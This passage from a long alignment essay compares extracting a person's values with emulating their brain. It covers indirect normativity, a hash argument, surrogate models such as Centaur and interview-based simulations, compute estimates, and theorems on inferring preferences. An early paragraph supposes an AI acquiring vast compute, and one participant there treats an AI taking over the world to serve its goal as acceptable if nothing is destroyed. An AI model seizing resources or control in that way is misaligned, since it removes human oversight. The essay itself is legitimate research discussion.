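How well the AI can estimate U also depends on the question. Nobody knows how to do better than a one-in-ten guess at the 10^100th digit of pi. Some facts about U look much easier. Almost any sane person would reject torture after almost any kind of reflection, so the AI would not need to know which thoughts Maria had or in what order. Other facts could be nearly as hard as the digit of pi. One participant pointed out that Maria has to build her surroundings from scratch, and that her early choices would affect her later ones. If she creates slightly different companions in the first week, she might hold different views on population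 ethics a thousand years later. Any conclusion that depends on such details would be hard to predict without running the whole process.

Estimating U could still take a lot of compute in practice, which would give the AI a reason to acquire more. One participant worried that the AI might consume the universe to get an answer. Another thought this unlikely, since an AI clever enough to see that taking over the world would serve U should also see that it ought to do so without destroying anything. That participant was more worried that an AI starting with a realistic amount of compute wouldn't manage to do anything.

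### Borrowing models and asking questions

An AI might not have to build its own model of humans, because people already have models of one another. People can predict what would upset a friend, for example, without having seen the friend's neurons. Christiano suggested that an AI could recognise that these models are powerful and use them, either by imitating the way people reason about each other or by asking people directly.

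The commenter rejected both options. An AI can't imitate human reasoning about humans without a usable model of a human, which it lacks. Asking seemed no better, because the AI would have to put its question in terms it understood, and in 2012 nobody could formally define "torture" in a way that would let a purely mathematical reasoner understand the reply.

The objection to asking is much weaker now than it was then. The participants imagined an AI that started with only mathematics and raw data and had to infer from them that people exist. Developers now train language models on huge amounts of human writing, and these models can discuss torture sensibly without any brain data. Such a system already has a rough model of human beings. It would still have to connect that model to the formal definition by recognising that the H in its goal stands for a person, but this would probably be easy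 if the designers explained the definition in English.

### The hash argument

The commenter also offered a stronger version of the objection, which replaces the brain data with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file into a string of bits that looks random. Calculating a file's hash is quick, but finding a file that produces a given hash is extremely hard, because for a good hash function nobody knows a much better method than trying one file after another until the hash matches.

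Let D be the recordings of Maria's brain and h their hash. Christiano's definition of H is

H = the simplest model that explains D.

The modified definition leaves out D and includes only h:

D = the file whose hash is h, and H = the simplest model that explains D.

The new definition adds a second impossible search to the one in the original, but nobody has to carry out either. Both definitions pick out the same D and H, and therefore the same U.

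A common hash has 256 bits, and a vast number of gigabyte-sized files share each 256-bit hash, so the search could return the wrong file. The commenter asked for a hash long enough to avoid this. Strictly, a hash must be at least as long as the recordings to guarantee that no two files share it. The modified definition would then still come with a gigabyte of data, which would look like noise but still determine everything that the recordings determine.

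The researchers who scanned Maria know where h came from, so they can infer, as confidently as before, that U probably gives torture a low score. An AI that has only the formal definition and h can't infer anything about how U scores torture unless it can break the hash. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the AI can make every inference about U that people can.

The argument works up to a point. Two definitions can be mathematically equivalent even if one of them is useless to anyone with limited compute. So even a clever AI with a precise goal needs a feasible way to work out from the definition what to do.

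The example also shows that people are confident about U because they know the recordings came from a human. Nobody has ever worked out from a brain scan alone that the person scanned dislikes torture.

The hash argument applies to an AI that reasons from the formal definition alone, but an AI with access to the outside world could find out that a laboratory made h from a scan of Maria. It could ask the laboratory for the original recordings and quickly confirm that their hash is h. It could also talk to Maria. So the suggestion that the AI could ask works about as well for a hash as for raw brain data.

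To do this, the AI must treat facts about the world as evidence about a mathematical question, as people do when they trust a calculator. Even a defender of Christiano's scheme had doubts about this step. The AI might be unable to reason about where its goal came from. Or, if it judged possible worlds by how short a program could generate them, it might decide that it was in a simulation run by someone with perverse motives and interpret its observations very differently.

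### Whether brain data are like a hash

The hash argument does not show that real brain data are as hard to work with as a hash. Designers of hash functions make sure that a nearly correct guess doesn't help anyone find the correct one. The hash of a file that is 99% right looks no more like h than the hash of a random file does, so a searcher can't tell when a guess is close.

A partly correct brain model can usually still predict some of the data. For example, a model that gets Maria's visual system roughly right and everything else wrong will predict the visual part of her recordings better than chance. A modeller can keep the visual part of the model and work on the rest. This makes it possible to fit a model in small steps, and it is the main reason to think that finding H would take far fewer tests than brute force.

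An experiment raised in the discussion shows both the promise and the danger. In May 2012 Wei Dai, in *Neuroimaging as alternative/supplement to cryonics*, took up Christiano's idea and suggested storing brain scans so that a future superintelligence could reconstruct people after death. One reply pointed to researchers who had reconstructed videos from the brain activity of people watching them. Another explained that the researchers had a model that predicted brain activity from video. To run it backwards, they assumed that whatever a person had seen was a weighted mixture of a few hundred YouTube clips and calculated the weights.

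The reconstructions were good enough to impress people, which would have been impossible if the scans were like a hash. But some had stray text floating across the picture because one of the clips in the mixture contained text. Some viewers mistook the words for the scanned person's subconscious thoughts. A reconstruction of someone's values could go wrong in the same way if the modeller's assumptions filled gaps in the data. The experiment also recovered only what people were looking at, which is much closer to the raw signal than what they care about.

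Brains may also be hash-like in that small changes in a network of neurons can have large effects on its behaviour. Christiano argued elsewhere that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions and a few observations are enough to rule it out. The argument is correct about how much data the search needs, but it doesn't apply to how much compute. A hash is the extreme case, since one comparison rules out almost any wrong file, yet finding the right file is hopeless. The search needs less compute when a model's errors point towards a better model.

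The analogy also understates the problem for extraction, because a brain scan loses a great deal of information, even though it obscures less than a hash does. A hash of the right length loses nothing, so someone with unlimited compute could recover the recordings exactly. In the replies to Dai's post, one person compared the plan to deleting 9,999 of every 10,000 bits of a program's output and expecting a sufficiently advanced mind to restore them. Another pointed out that even if a brain can be stored in 10^10 bits, it doesn't follow that any 10^10 bits of measurements will determine it. If the scans have lost the details that distinguish Maria's values from someone else's, no amount of compute will recover them from the scans.

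## The view that extraction costs less than emulation

Some people think extraction would be much easier than emulation because a surrogate model could learn someone's values without simulating neurons. They give three reasons. First, predicting a choice requires far less detail than reproducing the mechanism behind it. Second, the brain's reward circuitry is small and largely the same in everyone, so researchers might have to work it out only once. Third, AI models trained on human writing already contain a great deal of knowledge about what people value.

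Experiments strongly support the claim that extraction takes less compute than emulation. Researchers have built surrogates that use a tiny fraction of the compute an emulation would, and the best predict people's answers to an opinion survey almost as accurately as those people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. But surrogates mostly capture what people have in common, and are much worse at telling individuals apart when the questions are unfamiliar.

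### Predicting choices without neurons

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing a brain: the task it solves (computational), the procedure it uses (algorithmic), and the neurons that carry out that procedure (implementation). An emulation copies the implementation. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) call detailed simulation at this level "computationally highly inefficient" and expect it to take many years. They also warn that a model confined to the higher levels could miss details that matter.

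Some predictions need very little detail. *The Neural Mechanisms of Value Construction* (Cross, 2022) describes an experiment in which 23 hungry volunteers bid up to $3 for each of 56 foods, then rated how much fat, protein, vitamins and so on each food contained. A weighted sum of four ratings (fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins) predicted the bids better than chance, and better than the volunteers' estimates of total calories did. Calculating the sum takes fewer than ten operations. A formula like this might correctly predict that Maria would pay $2 for a bar of chocolate, but it has no term for her resolution to eat less sugar, so it would probably be wrong on the days when she keeps that resolution.

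In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a much more general surrogate, Centaur, from a language model. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text, including the instructions, what each participant saw, and every choice in order. The transcripts cover 60,092 people and 10.7 million choices. They left the 70 billion parameters of the language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, unchanged and trained a small set of extra parameters, 0.15% as many, to predict each participant's next choice from the transcript so far.

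Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had held back. The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a 64% chance, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. The gain is modest, but Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

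Centaur also predicted choices reasonably well in some experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar learning task with magic carpets, and Centaur typically assigned a 60% probability to the participant's actual choice, compared with 53% for Llama. Another added a third option to a two-option gambling task, and the figures were 66% and 54%. Both models did much worse on logical reasoning, a subject missing from the training data, where the figures were 19% and 15%. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also predicted behaviour well in new experiments on moral decisions and economic games, which are closer to values than most of the tasks it was trained on.

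Other researchers doubt that Centaur has learned much about how people think. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which participants must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur predicted people's choices worse than a model designed for the task. When it did the task itself, it made many more errors than people do, both by sticking with an old rule after it had changed and by abandoning a rule that still worked.

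Centaur may also be taking a shortcut by relying on people's tendency to repeat their choices. Its input includes all of a participant's earlier choices in the session. If someone has picked the left-hand slot machine eight times in a row, a model can reasonably predict "left" for the ninth without using the payouts. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) gives precise versions of this hypothesis. In the strongest, the choice history contains all the available information about the next choice, so a model could predict it just as accurately without the instructions, options or outcomes. In a weaker version, the model uses the transcript's layout to find the choices but doesn't use the meaning of the surrounding sentences.

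This matters for extraction because a model that relies on habit can predict Maria's choices without revealing her reasons, and it would fail whenever she broke the habit. Centaur's training data also include almost nothing about individuals except their choices. Binz and colleagues would like to add details such as age and personality so that future versions can capture individual differences.

### Simulating people from interviews

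A more direct way to model a person is to ask them many questions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer asked for their life stories and views on social issues, and generated follow-up questions. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

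To simulate a participant, Park and colleagues put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. In other versions they used the participant's survey answers, or both, leaving out the answers to the questions they were asking the model. They also removed 27 survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. They originally used OpenAI's GPT-4o and later repeated the analysis with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The results below are from Claude Opus 5.5 unless marked otherwise in the table.

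| Method | Survey answers that matched the participant's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

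People often divide a simulation's accuracy by the participant's own consistency, which here gives 72.8 / 79.5, or 92%. That figure is flattering, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer and the participant's own consistency the simulation closes. Simulations built from interviews alone close half of it, and those built from interviews and surveys close two thirds. This is still a remarkable result for a model that used no data from the person's brain.

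The simulations did not do nearly as well in the economic games, such as one in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographic details were off by 0.27 on average, and predictions from interviews and surveys by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players also behaved more like people trying to maximise their earnings than the real players did, and richer data did not reduce this difference.

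Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what values they express, without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If Maria tells the interviewer that she has given up sugar, a simulation will probably predict that she refuses the chocolate. Whether that is a mistake depends on which meaning of "values" the investigator is using. If she usually gives in, the simulation predicts her momentary preference badly, but its answer could be closer to what she would endorse on reflection.

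### What language models already know about values

The simulations from demographic details are some of the best evidence for the third argument. Given only facts such as age, sex and politics, the language model predicted answers as well as someone who had the survey results and always picked the most popular answer. The model had not seen those results, so it must have learned a good deal about American opinion from its training.

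Some sceptics of brain emulation conclude that nobody needs an emulated person as a reference copy of human values. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments, confessions, novels, court judgments and advice columns. Researchers can also interview and survey living people, whereas the scanning methods that could support an emulation destroy the brain. On this view, an emulation might still add a little, but probably too late to influence how companies build the first very powerful AI systems.

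Even small models can make useful predictions about groups. The model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual records. When two groups differ in their opinions, it gets the direction of the difference right 84.3% of the time.

This argument is strongest for values that nearly everyone shares, such as a dislike of torture, because predicting that Maria would endorse them requires no data about her. It is much weaker for judgments on which thoughtful people disagree. Even a model that represents the full range of human opinion on population ethics would need information about Maria to predict which view she would settle on. Writing is also a selective record, because people choose what to write down and how they want others to see them.

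### A reward system that people share

The argument from reward circuitry depends on a distinction between innate drives and what people learn. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch during life, which includes the cortex, and a part that supplies innate drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He estimates that the learning part makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. If he is right, the part that determines what people innately find rewarding is a small fraction of what an emulation has to model.

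Mineault and colleagues include the idea in their roadmap, under inferring the brain's loss and reward functions (the quantities that a system learns to reduce or increase). They propose combining several methods, including training artificial networks on different tasks to see which come to resemble the brain, comparing related species, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, although any given behaviour fits many different goals. They describe many of the roadmap's proposals as "in embryonic form", and nobody has yet produced a human reward function in this way.

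*Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) suggests dividing human values into three groups, which show what such a function might contain. Some values come from reward systems that all mammals share, such as care, play, fear, rage and grief. Others are human elaborations of these systems, such as belonging to a group, telling stories and giving gifts. The rest are products of deliberation and thousands of years of cultural change.

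Knowing the shared part would help an AI learn the rest from fewer examples. Suppose Maria's values were one of a billion equally likely possibilities (an invented number). Identifying them would take about 30 yes-or-no questions at best, because each answer can only halve the number that remain. If knowledge of human reward systems had already reduced the possibilities to a thousand, 10 questions might be enough. Sarma and colleagues add that such knowledge could make some safety techniques practical that would otherwise need too much compute. They consider the many failures to reproduce findings in psychology and biology a serious obstacle, and they recommend starting with a replication programme.

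Even a perfect account of the shared reward system would not describe Maria's values. It would explain why chocolate tastes good to her, but not why she has resolved to eat less of it. That depends on what she has read about health, what her mother said about her weight, and many other things that happened to her. The reward system is a bit like the rules of chess, which fit on a page and are the same for everyone, but aren't enough to predict how a particular person plays.

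One could try to reproduce Maria's values by training a learning system with her reward function on her experiences. This might not take much compute. If the system needed 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for matching the brain's abilities, 30 years of experience would take about 10^24 FLOP. That is a thirtieth of the compute needed to emulate her brain for one year at 10^18 FLOP/s. However, nobody has a record of everything Maria has seen, heard and felt since she was born, which the training would require. A connectome may preserve the effects of those experiences.

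### Reading values from brain scans

Brain scans could in principle supply some of what interviews miss. In the food experiment, the volunteers made their bids inside an fMRI scanner. Cross and colleagues then trained a linear classifier, a program that takes a weighted sum of the activity in many small blocks of tissue, to tell whether a person was looking at a food they valued highly or one they did not. They trained it on three scanning runs and tested it on the fourth. The classifier was reliably more accurate than chance when it used activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. The researchers could also decode value from all six other brain areas they examined, including the amygdala and several parts of the frontal lobe.

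This is a case of extracting values from brain data, and it took very little compute. But the classifier only sorted foods into two groups, and the researchers could train it only because the volunteers had already told them what each food was worth, so it doesn't replace asking people. The foods in the test run had also appeared in one of the training runs.

In another experiment in Cross's thesis, people switched between valuing single items and valuing bundles, and their brain activity reflected how good an option was relative to the others on offer, not its absolute value. This suggests a deeper difficulty, because the same level of activity could mean "worth $2" in one setting and "worth $20" in another. A decoder that accurately estimated how much Maria values her afternoon snacks might badly misestimate how much she values her job.

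A team of AI safety researchers tried to use brain scans to teach language models about morality. They took fMRI recordings of people reading short stories about harmful, disgusting or harmless acts, and trained four small models to predict the recordings from the stories. They hoped this would improve the models' scores on ETHICS, a collection of everyday moral judgments. After 450 training runs, they found no consistent improvement. One model gained between 1 and 2.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

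The result is weak evidence about whether brain data can help in general. Training on the scans did not make the models' internal activity any more similar to brain activity, which suggests that the models learned little from them. The recordings also reduced each moment of thought to 1,024 numbers, and fMRI measures blood flow, not the firing of neurons. The largest model reached 92% on the ordinary ETHICS questions and 79% on a harder set, so the models had already learned from text most of what the test could measure.

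Much larger datasets are coming. Meta is funding a Digital Brain Project, coordinated by the Rothschild Hospital Foundation (2026) in Paris, that will give nine research groups $500,000 each to record brain activity during natural experiences such as watching films. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a model that predicts how the brain will respond to almost any sight or sound.

Stanford University has a separate effort with a similar name, the Stanford Digital Brain Project. It plans to record roughly 100 people over five years for a total of about 14,000 hours, or 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The article notes that questions remain about the project's usefulness and feasibility. The researchers will combine a powerful type of fMRI, which shows activity to within about a millimetre, with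 magnetic sensors that show its timing to within a millisecond. The first of ten planned campaigns covers watching and listening, attention, memory and language, none of which directly measures what people value.

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *The Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesizes that a model trained to match fMRI, magnetic recordings and behaviour together might predict brain activity in finer detail than any of the recordings contain, perhaps as fine as electrodes inside the brain can record. This could help extraction recover details that are similar from one brain to the next, because the model can learn them from many people, but not a detail that is unique to one person and left no trace in any of that person's recordings.

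### The compute for surrogates and for one year of emulation

Few of these researchers report how much compute they used, so most of the figures here are rough estimates. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and training one from scratch takes about six. Training only a small set of extra parameters, as Binz and colleagues did, takes about four. Centaur's training data contain 254 million tokens, so tuning it took about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. Binz and colleagues report that the job took five days on one Nvidia A100 chip, which roughly matches this estimate.

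Suppose that a 27-billion-parameter model, the size of the smaller one Park and colleagues trained, simulates one of their participants and reads 20,000 tokens about the person before every four questions. Answering 150 questions then takes about 4 × 10^16 FLOP. Claude Opus 5.5 would need more compute, but Anthropic has not published its size.

Stanford's *The Enigma Project* trains models of brain activity on recordings of animals' neurons, what the animals see and what they do. These models have about a billion parameters, a typical size for brain-activity models. The estimate below assumes that a model of this size makes one pass through 14,000 hours of recordings at 1,000 tokens per second, a rate chosen for illustration.

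The last column shows how much brain time an emulation could cover with the same compute, at 10^18 FLOP/s.

| Task | Compute (FLOP) | Equivalent emulation time |
|---|---|---|
| Training a classifier to decode one person's food values from fMRI | 10^10 | 10 billionths of a second |
| Answering 150 survey questions as one person | 4 × 10^16 | 0.04 seconds |
| Tuning Centaur | 7 × 10^19 | About a minute |
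| Training a brain-activity model on 14,000 hours of recordings | 3 × 10^20 | 5 minutes |
| All 450 runs of the fMRI and morality experiment | At most 4 × 10^20 | 7 minutes |
| Training Llama 3.1 70B from scratch | 6 × 10^24 | 10 weeks |
| Training a frontier language model | Up to about 10^26 | 3 years |
| **Emulating one person for a year** | **3 × 10^25** | **1 year** |

The extra compute for each person is negligible. Answering 150 questions on behalf of all eight billion people would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as emulating one person for ten years. Collecting the data costs more. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, while the compute for one simulated participant would cost about six cents at $2 per chip-hour.

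Most of the compute goes into training the underlying language model, which can take as much as emulating someone for several months or even years. The surrogates would not work without this training, so it would be misleading to leave it out. But one training run serves everyone, and companies have already paid for it for other reasons. Emulation also requires shared research, such as finding out how synapses learn, and the table leaves that out too.

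If a surrogate is good enough, extraction takes far less compute than emulation, and this would hold even if the estimates for surrogates were a thousand times too low. The dispute is therefore entirely about whether a surrogate is good enough.

### Whether surrogates work in new situations

The main objection is that a surrogate learns patterns in the data and may fail when a situation breaks those patterns. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model that is trained on someone's diary and invents childhood memories. They attribute this to an information bottleneck, because a diary contains far less information than it would take to specify its writer's brain. Many different brains could have produced the same diary, and they would behave differently in situations it doesn't cover.

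Maria's diary would contain far less information than a specification of her brain. If she wrote 300 words a day for 30 years, the diary would contain about 3.3 million words, or about 3 × 10^7 bits at a generous 10 bits per word. Even Christiano's low estimate for specifying a brain, 10^10 bits, is about 300 times as large.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of this objection so far in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model that person's earlier answers to over 500 questions on topics such as personality, thinking and finances. They then recruited 1,784 of these people for 19 new studies, on subjects from political attitudes and privacy to luxury shopping, and compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with error expressed as a fraction of the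 answer scale.

| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Nearly nine tenths of the improvement over random answers came from the language model's general knowledge. Adding 500 answers from the person improved accuracy by only 0.014, and the difference between the full twin and one that had only demographic facts was not statistically significant. The correlations are more encouraging, because they measure how well the twins distinguish one person from another and they rise with more data. But a correlation of 0.20 is low, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

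The gap between the two measures explains how a surrogate can look accurate while learning hardly anything about the individual. If most people choose 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, a model that always answers 4 will rarely be far off. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem when language models predicted people's personality scores from those people's writing. The predictions often stayed close to the population average or to the model's default. GPT-4 did better than the other models, but only for some traits.

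These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, probably in part because the questions differed. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new things, while an opinion survey resembles the opinion surveys and life stories used to build the simulations. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more.

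Better models and data may also have helped. Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's tests, which checks whether a simulation's answers more often match the person's or those of a generic simulation given no information about anyone. With only demographic details, the simulation matched the generic one 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, it matched the generic one 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. So the lack of individuality that Peng and colleagues found can be avoided, at least on familiar kinds of question. Park and colleagues' richer data brought no improvement on the economic games, which suggests that the problem remains for less familiar kinds.

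Supporters of surrogates can reply that an account of someone's values doesn't have to contain everything in the person's brain. It would not matter if a surrogate made up Maria's memory of her sixth birthday as long as it was right about what she cares about. Values might take much less information to specify than memories do. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a small amount of information about a person seems to be enough for nearly the same accuracy. But if the other 96 minutes of a two-hour interview add only about two percentage points, a third or fourth hour of the same kind of interview is unlikely to close the rest of the gap.

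Other kinds of data might help more. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, and cite earlier work in which a log of someone's everyday computer use helped predict their later behaviour. Animal research also suggests that a surrogate can capture some of the underlying mechanism if the data are rich enough. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a model of one mouse's visual cortex that predicted the types and locations of thousands of neurons and the connections between them. The researchers confirmed the predictions with electron microscope images of the same brain. However, no one can record a living person's neurons in nearly that much detail.

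A surrogate also has an advantage over a diary, because its subject may still be alive. If the model's prediction of how Maria would respond to a new situation is uncertain, someone can describe the situation to her and ask. This would fix many of the errors that Peng and colleagues found, provided the model could identify its uncertain predictions. Asking her works best for questions she can answer in an afternoon.

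In the short run, an accurate emulation should still handle unexpected situations better than a surrogate, because it would respond through the same mechanisms as the original brain. Over years, that advantage would depend on how accurately the emulation reproduced the brain's learning rules.

Long reflection is the hardest case for surrogates. Park and colleagues compared their simulations with answers that people gave two weeks apart, and none of the experiments above tested whether a surrogate could predict how someone's views would change over decades. Language models were trained on many accounts of people changing their minds, in memoirs, letters and histories, and might have learned something from them about where reflection tends to lead. But these accounts cover at most one human lifetime. No one has any examples for training or checking a surrogate that predicts what Maria would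 conclude after a thousand years with unlimited computing power.

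## The view that more compute does not solve extraction

A perfect emulation of Maria would predict everything she does, and so would a perfect surrogate. Some researchers argue that neither would be enough to work out what she values, because many different sets of values could produce the same behaviour. If so, comparing the compute needed for extraction with the compute needed for emulation misses the main difficulty.

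This view is right that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify people's values, however much of it there is. Extraction also requires assumptions about how people make mistakes. Some are easy to accept, such as that people do not consistently aim for what they least want. It is harder to choose assumptions when thoughtful people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

### Unlimited data and unlimited compute

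In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano imagined a researcher with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The researcher must use the table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem "wide open".

The table would contain far more than anyone could learn by running an emulation, even for a million years, because it covers every life Maria might have led. It would make predicting her trivial. But an AI that imitates her perfectly also makes all her mistakes. To do better than Maria on her behalf, the AI has to know which of her actions were mistakes, and making the model more accurate doesn't help with this.

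Christiano thought the problem was manageable in narrow domains, such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is good enough. He didn't expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company. He thought describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals was no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He could imagine cognitive science producing an answer, but thought it more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

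### One pattern of choices, five explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. They split an explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A planner p turns R into a policy, which specifies how the person would act. The explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person actually follows.

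Suppose Maria always takes a chocolate from a bowl when she is tired and always walks past the bowl when she is rested. At least five explanations fit this behavior perfectly.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What an AI serving this goal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Chocolate when tired, none when rested | Picks what she wants most | Offer chocolate when she is tired |
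| Anti-rational | Chocolate when rested, none when tired | Picks what she wants least | Offer chocolate when she is rested |
| No goal | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule, "take when tired, pass when rested" | Anything at all |
| Weak-willed | Never to eat chocolate | Picks what she wants when rested and the opposite when tired | Take the bowl away |
| Inhibited | Always to eat chocolate | Picks what she wants when tired and the opposite when rested | Keep the bowl full |

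The theorem applies the same construction to any behaviour. In the rational explanation, R gives 1 to whatever Maria does and 0 to everything else, so a planner that picks the highest reward reproduces her behaviour. In the anti-rational explanation, every reward has the opposite sign and the planner picks the lowest. In the third explanation, every reward is 0 and the planner ignores rewards and outputs π.

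More generally, for any goal, there is some planner that connects it to Maria's behaviour. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows her entire policy. They also cite an earlier result that whatever an AI does without knowing her goal, there is some possible goal by which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible amount.

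Few people would take the anti-rational explanation seriously. The last two rows are more troubling, because they are also exact opposites but both are believable. One friend of Maria's might say she gives in to temptation when she is tired. Another might say she loves chocolate and only lets herself enjoy it when she is too tired to worry about her weight.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

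When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule of thumb known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by program length, as Christiano's definition of H does, and they argue that the rule fails here.

Any complete explanation of Maria's behaviour can generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The first three explanations consist of that program plus a few lines. If the program took 10^10 bits, Christiano's guess for a brain, and the additions took 1,000 bits (an invented number), each of the three would be within one part in ten million of the minimum length. Reversing the rewards and the planner, which also takes only a few lines, turns the weak-willed explanation into the inhibited one, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

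Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the minimum, because it has to include a lot of detail about human error. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

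This part of the argument is weaker. Critics have pointed out that a reasonable explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if the brain really works that way. Similar reasoning would undermine physics, because a physicist could replace simple laws and a starting state with a starting state that contains the whole history of the universe and laws that do nothing. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

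However, the objection does not address the problem of reversed goals. Two physical theories that make the same predictions in every possible experiment are equally useful for prediction, but an AI that wants to help Maria also has to decide whether to take the bowl away. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes between attributing preferences to people in order to predict their behavior and doing so in order to satisfy those preferences.

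### Adding assumptions about mistakes

People infer one another's preferences every day and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope the rest can be inferred from a small set of them and enough data.

The simplest assumption is that people are rational apart from random noise. Economists have used it for decades, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey its results in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Route choice is the kind of narrow domain in which Christiano expected the approach to work.

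Even for a rational person, behaviour leaves some ambiguity. If Maria faces 10 situations with two actions in each, there are 20 rewards to find but only 10 independent choice probabilities to find them from. Many reward functions therefore fit equally well, including all those of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (average of h over the situations that may follow) − h(s),

where r is the true reward for action a in situation s, h is any function of the situation, and β is how much the next period counts compared with the present one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same result and notes that it holds however rich the data are.

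For example, suppose colleagues always stop to chat with Maria when she takes a chocolate. Perhaps the chocolate is worth 1 to her and the chat nothing. With β = 0.9, setting h to −1.11 for the chat and 0 elsewhere gives a second reward function in which the chocolate is worth nothing and the chat is worth 1.11. The chat comes one period later, so it counts for 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1, and she behaves the same way under both functions. The two functions make different predictions only when circumstances change. If her colleagues stopped chatting with her, she would still take the chocolate under the first function but would have no reason to under the second.

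More data can fix this kind of ambiguity if it comes from different circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching a person in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the person is rational apart from noise. If Maria makes systematic mistakes, more environments won't necessarily help, which is why Mindermann and Armstrong consider their problem worse than the traditional one.

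Several recent papers make weaker assumptions and accept less definite answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) infers goals from several imperfect people, given a limit on how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. Each person's behaviour rules out some reward functions, and with enough variety, the method can recover the goals under which the best behaviour is optimal, even if nobody behaves nearly that well. However, someone has to supply the limits, and if a limit is too strict, the method may discard the true goal. The remaining reward functions can also include useless ones, such as one that rates every action equally.

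*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that produces approximately the same behaviour as the exact one, without trying to recover the exact one. In some games even this is impossible. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also treats an agent's beliefs about the world as only partly identifiable, and examines which actions remain possible in new situations. Beliefs matter because someone who picks up a tin of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label.

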